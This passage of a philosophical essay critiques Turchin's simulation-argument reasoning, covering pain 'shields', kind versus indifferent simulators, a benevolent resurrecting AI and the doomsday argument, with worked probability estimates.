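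Turchin's own good fortune barely supports his shield, though. If the simulator plants false memories, a shielded man who had been badly burnt would remember agony just as an unshielded man would, so having no such memory is equally likely with or without a shield. Being free of agony at this moment does count slightly in favour of the shield. An 80-year life has about 467,000 waking hours. If an unshielded person would spend 10 of them in agony, being free of it now makes a shield more likely by a factor of about 1.00002.

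There also seems to be little reason to give the faking shield an initial probability as high as 10%. The same explanation could dismiss any report of anything. We usually assume that people who have brains like ours and scream as we would also feel what we would feel. We would want independent evidence of a threshold before doubting this only above some level of pain. The doubt also shouldn't change how patients are treated, since a doctor who thought there was an 11% chance that a screaming patient felt nothing would still have to give her morphine.

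Feeling no pain during an injury is weak evidence of a shield, because the body can suppress pain in an emergency. In 1844 a lion seized the missionary David Livingstone by the shoulder and shook him. He later wrote that he had known exactly what was happening but felt neither pain nor terror, and he suggested that this was "a merciful provision by our benevolent Creator". We should expect stories like his in an unsimulated world too. Bostrom says much the same about supposed glitches in the simulation, since people misremember, hallucinate and deceive themselves whether or not they are simulated. Any simulators could end the uncertainty whenever they liked, for instance by making a window pop up in front of us with an announcement.

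### Kind and indifferent simulators

The suffering in our world might still be evidence about who would be simulating it. If kind simulators mostly refuse to run worlds in which children die of cancer, our simulator, if we have one, is probably indifferent, as Turchin and colleagues argue. Such refusals would also make it less likely that we are simulated at all, but perhaps not by much. Their example is a fall from 99.999% to 99.9%.

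A probability of 99.999% means 99,999 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and 99.9% means 999. The example therefore assumes that kind hosts would have run 99% of the simulations. If kind hosts were a larger majority, the probability could fall much further, as in the earlier example where it dropped from 99% to 9%. Turchin and colleagues don't estimate how common kindness is among simulators, so their figures only illustrate the logic.

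Their exception for shields also weakens their conclusion about our host. Suppose one in a hundred of the kind hosts goes ahead after all, with a shield that fakes the reports. Those hosts would add about 990 simulated people to the 999 who have indifferent hosts. People who aren't in agony couldn't tell the two kinds of world apart, so about half of the simulated people who see children dying of cancer would have a kind host.

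Turchin's critic also argued that a benevolent AI is less likely to be simulating us because we aren't in a happy world. A benevolent AI with the resources to resurrect the 110 billion or so people who have died would probably have plenty left over to create new people in happy worlds. Those worlds would need less computing power than ours because they could do without the empty space and complicated physics. If the AI made 99 happy people for every resurrected one, only 1% of its people would live through a history like ours.

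Turchin answered that this was a variant of the doomsday argument, which he considers even more controversial than the simulation argument. The doomsday argument treats each of us as a random sample from all the people who will ever live. If there were going to be trillions, we would be unlikely to be among roughly the first hundred billion, so there probably won't be that many. Bostrom explains why someone could accept the simulation argument and reject this one. Under his principle, people should base the probability that they belong to a group on its size only when they have no information about which group they are in. We can't tell whether we are simulated, but we know that we aren't in a world of bliss. The critic therefore needs the stronger assumption that we should reason as if we might have been any of the people the AI created.

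The evidence from a toothache doesn't depend on that assumption. Someone with a toothache can be certain that no simulator is blocking toothaches for them. A woman in the worst hour of an endometriosis attack can rule out a simulator who would have spared her that pain, but not one who blocks only worse pain or whose shield has just failed.
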